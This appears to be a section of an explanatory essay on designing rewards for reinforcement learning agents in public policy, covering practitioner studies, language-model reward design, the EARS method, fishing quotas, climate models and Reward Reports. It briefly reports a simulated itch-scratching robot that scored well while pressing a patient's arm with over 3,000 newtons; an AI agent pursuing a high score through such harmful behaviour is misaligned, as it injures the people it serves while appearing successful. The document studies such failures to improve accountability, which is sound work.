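Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, gave 11 practitioners a simulated moon lander whose reward has eight adjustable weights. The practitioners saw 15 pairs of landings and knew which of each pair an expert preferred. Six of them also saw a running score, from −1 to 1, for how well their weights matched the expert's choices. Agents trained on these six people's rewards landed on target 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the other five. The groups are tiny, and the spread of the 20% figure implies that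 one of the five rewards worked almost perfectly and the other four hardly at all. The score saved little work, as people adjusted the weights 44 times on average with it and 50 times without it.

Language models can now design rewards by writing them as code, training an agent, reading the results and revising the code. In one round described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a model wrote eight rewards for pressing a button with a robot arm, and the resulting agents' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The researchers tested 30 refinements to such systems, and only four clearly helped.

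High scores did not guarantee acceptable behaviour. One simulated robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Two of the researchers rated recordings of the agents, and their ratings correlated at 0.83 on whether the agent had completed the task, but only at 0.54 on whether it had done so naturally. People may likewise find it easier to agree on whether a carbon target was met than on whether the way it was met was acceptable.

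Textbooks advise designers to reward the result they want, not the way to achieve it. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) instead advises them to be specific about how the result should be achieved. In public policy, the result and the way to achieve it overlap, because a recession on the way to a target is also an outcome for the people who live through it.

*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* takes the agent out of the design process altogether. Its method, EARS, works in four steps:

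1. One language model plays a stakeholder and another a facilitator. They discuss the task and agree on a few measurable quantities, such as critical cases and the strictness of a lockdown.
2. A program invents pairs of outcomes by drawing values for these quantities. The two outcomes in a pair differ in at most two of them.
3. A judge says which outcome is better. The program picks the pairs on which the weights that still seem possible disagree most.
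4. The program finds weights that fit the answers.

The researchers used the same agreement score to compare each learned reward with a hidden formula on 500 simulated episodes. In the pandemic task, EARS scored 0.94 when the answers to 2,000 comparisons were based on the hidden formula, and 0.73 when that formula also included the political cost of restrictions. When a language model answered from a detailed written description instead, the scores fell to 0.71 and 0.32. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in turning a description of people's priorities into consistent judgments.

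Because EARS trains no agent, designers can't overfit the reward to an algorithm, but they also don't find out whether an agent can learn from that reward. People have not yet judged the invented outcomes, some of which could never happen. If a language model stands in for the stakeholder, its output also determines which quantities count.

### Fishing quotas and climate measures

When an agent has a public task, choosing its reward is also a use of power. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with an agent that sets fishing quotas. The agent observes the number of fish and chooses a quota, and its reward is the catch. Its designers could instead have described the fish as part of a larger ecosystem, or let the agent close certain waters at certain times. Each version would lead to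 different advice and favour different people.

Chapman and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power. Whoever writes the reward decides whose interests count. Whoever determines which rewards are possible sets the agenda. Whoever defines the states and actions shapes what everybody else takes for granted. Their climate example is the agent built by Strnad and colleagues, which can recommend only carbon taxes, renewable subsidies and nature protection. A company that supplied such a system would have a financial interest in which measures it included, even if elected politicians made the final decision.

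Chapman and colleagues also worry about liability. If the fish stock collapses, a court may ask whether the developer could have foreseen it. The developer can answer that the agent learned its behaviour from experience, but some failures follow directly from the reward. Suppose the stock grows by 5% a year and the discount factor is 0.9. A tonne of fish left in the sea becomes 1.05 tonnes next year, which the agent values at 0.945 tonnes today, so it does best to catch everything at once. A developer who had published both numbers would find it hard to argue that the collapse was unforeseeable.

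The paper recommends consulting the affected communities, using open software, documenting how developers tuned and trained the agent, and settling who is legally responsible. In 2022, most environmental uses of reinforcement learning were still proposals, so the paper is warning about possible problems rather than reporting findings about real quotas.

### The modeller's freedom

Economists had a similar dispute about integrated assessment models. In *The Use and Misuse of Models for Climate Policy*, Pindyck (2015) calls the models "close to useless as tools for policy analysis". Pindyck argues that modellers can choose so many inputs freely that they can obtain almost any result and make a personal opinion look scientific.

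The main example is the social cost of carbon, the harm done by one more tonne of carbon dioxide. William Nordhaus put it at $11, while Nicholas Stern's results imply over $200. They used different models, but Pindyck attributes most of the gap to the discount rate. A US government working group chose a rate of 3% that all its members could accept, and arrived at about $33.

Defenders of the models reply that experts who advise without a model still rely on one in their heads, so it is better to write that model down. The same argument applies to rewards. A government that sets a carbon tax by negotiation also trades income against warming, but nobody can look up how much income it was willing to give up to reduce warming by a given amount.

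Pindyck's own alternative supports this reply. Under it, experts would agree on a few possible catastrophes and their probabilities, for example a 20% chance of losing 10% of output in 50 years, a 10% chance of losing 30% and a 5% chance of losing half. The expected loss is then 7.5% of output. At a discount rate of 1%, the present value is 61% of that loss; at 5%, it is only 9%. The discount rate still has a large effect, but anyone can see it and redo the calculation.

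### What a written reward leaves out

A published reward shows the final objective but not how the designers chose it. If they tried 20 rewards and kept the one whose carbon price they liked, the formula mainly reflects that preference.

*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document that would fill this gap. In a Reward Report, designers state what a system optimises, why they chose that objective, what they expect to happen and what evidence would prove them wrong. They update the report as they change the system or learn about its effects. Gilbert and colleagues argue that Model Cards, which describe trained models, don't record these choices or what happens after release. They provide example reports for a chatbot, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller.

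For an agent that sets a carbon price, a report could list every reward the designers tried and the path each produced. It would also need to include the discount factor, the end date and the rule for ending an episode, since any of these can change the result as much as the reward. Because the designers write the report, it helps outsiders only if someone can check it.

### Which reward is easier to contest?

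A binary end-state test is easier for outsiders to understand than a dense reward. Each limit is in a familiar unit, and people can see whether a finished path meets it. Anyone can ask why the carbon limit is 480 parts per million and not 450, or why the test ignores jobs.

A weighted index is harder to interpret. As we saw, GCAM-Gym's four weights are not a statement of priorities, although they look like one. Some weights, such as Wolf's rule that each measure in use halves the year's reward, have no meaning outside the simulator. Designers can reduce this problem by expressing everything in money, as Knox and colleagues suggest. For example, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at $11.6 million in 2020, a figure people can debate.

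However, outsiders can learn more from the index about the choice between paths. In the earlier example, one carbon-price path is cheaper and ends at 1.99°C, while the other costs more and ends at 1.80°C. GCAM-Gym's formula gives the cooler path a higher score. An outsider can calculate that the cheaper path would win only if the cost weight rose from 0.30 to more than 0.60, and can argue for that change.

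Both paths pass a binary test of 2°C, so which one is chosen depends on the learning algorithm or on chance. Someone who prefers the cheaper, warmer path can't secure it by arguing for a different temperature limit, because the cooler path meets every limit that the warmer one does. They would have to notice that the test ignores cost, and then call for a limit on cost as well.

The two rewards also differ in when people can hold the designers to account. If the reward depends only on conditions in 2060, people can't check the result until then, when the designers may have retired. An index that counts every period produces forecasts of temperature and cost that people can compare with events from 2030 onwards.

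Most outsiders can contest the binary test more easily, but only as a definition of success. To contest the choice among successful paths, they also need the designers to publish a range of those paths and explain how they picked one. Keeping the objectives separate until after training, as JUSTICE does for climate and output, would let people see some of these alternatives before anyone fixed the weights.
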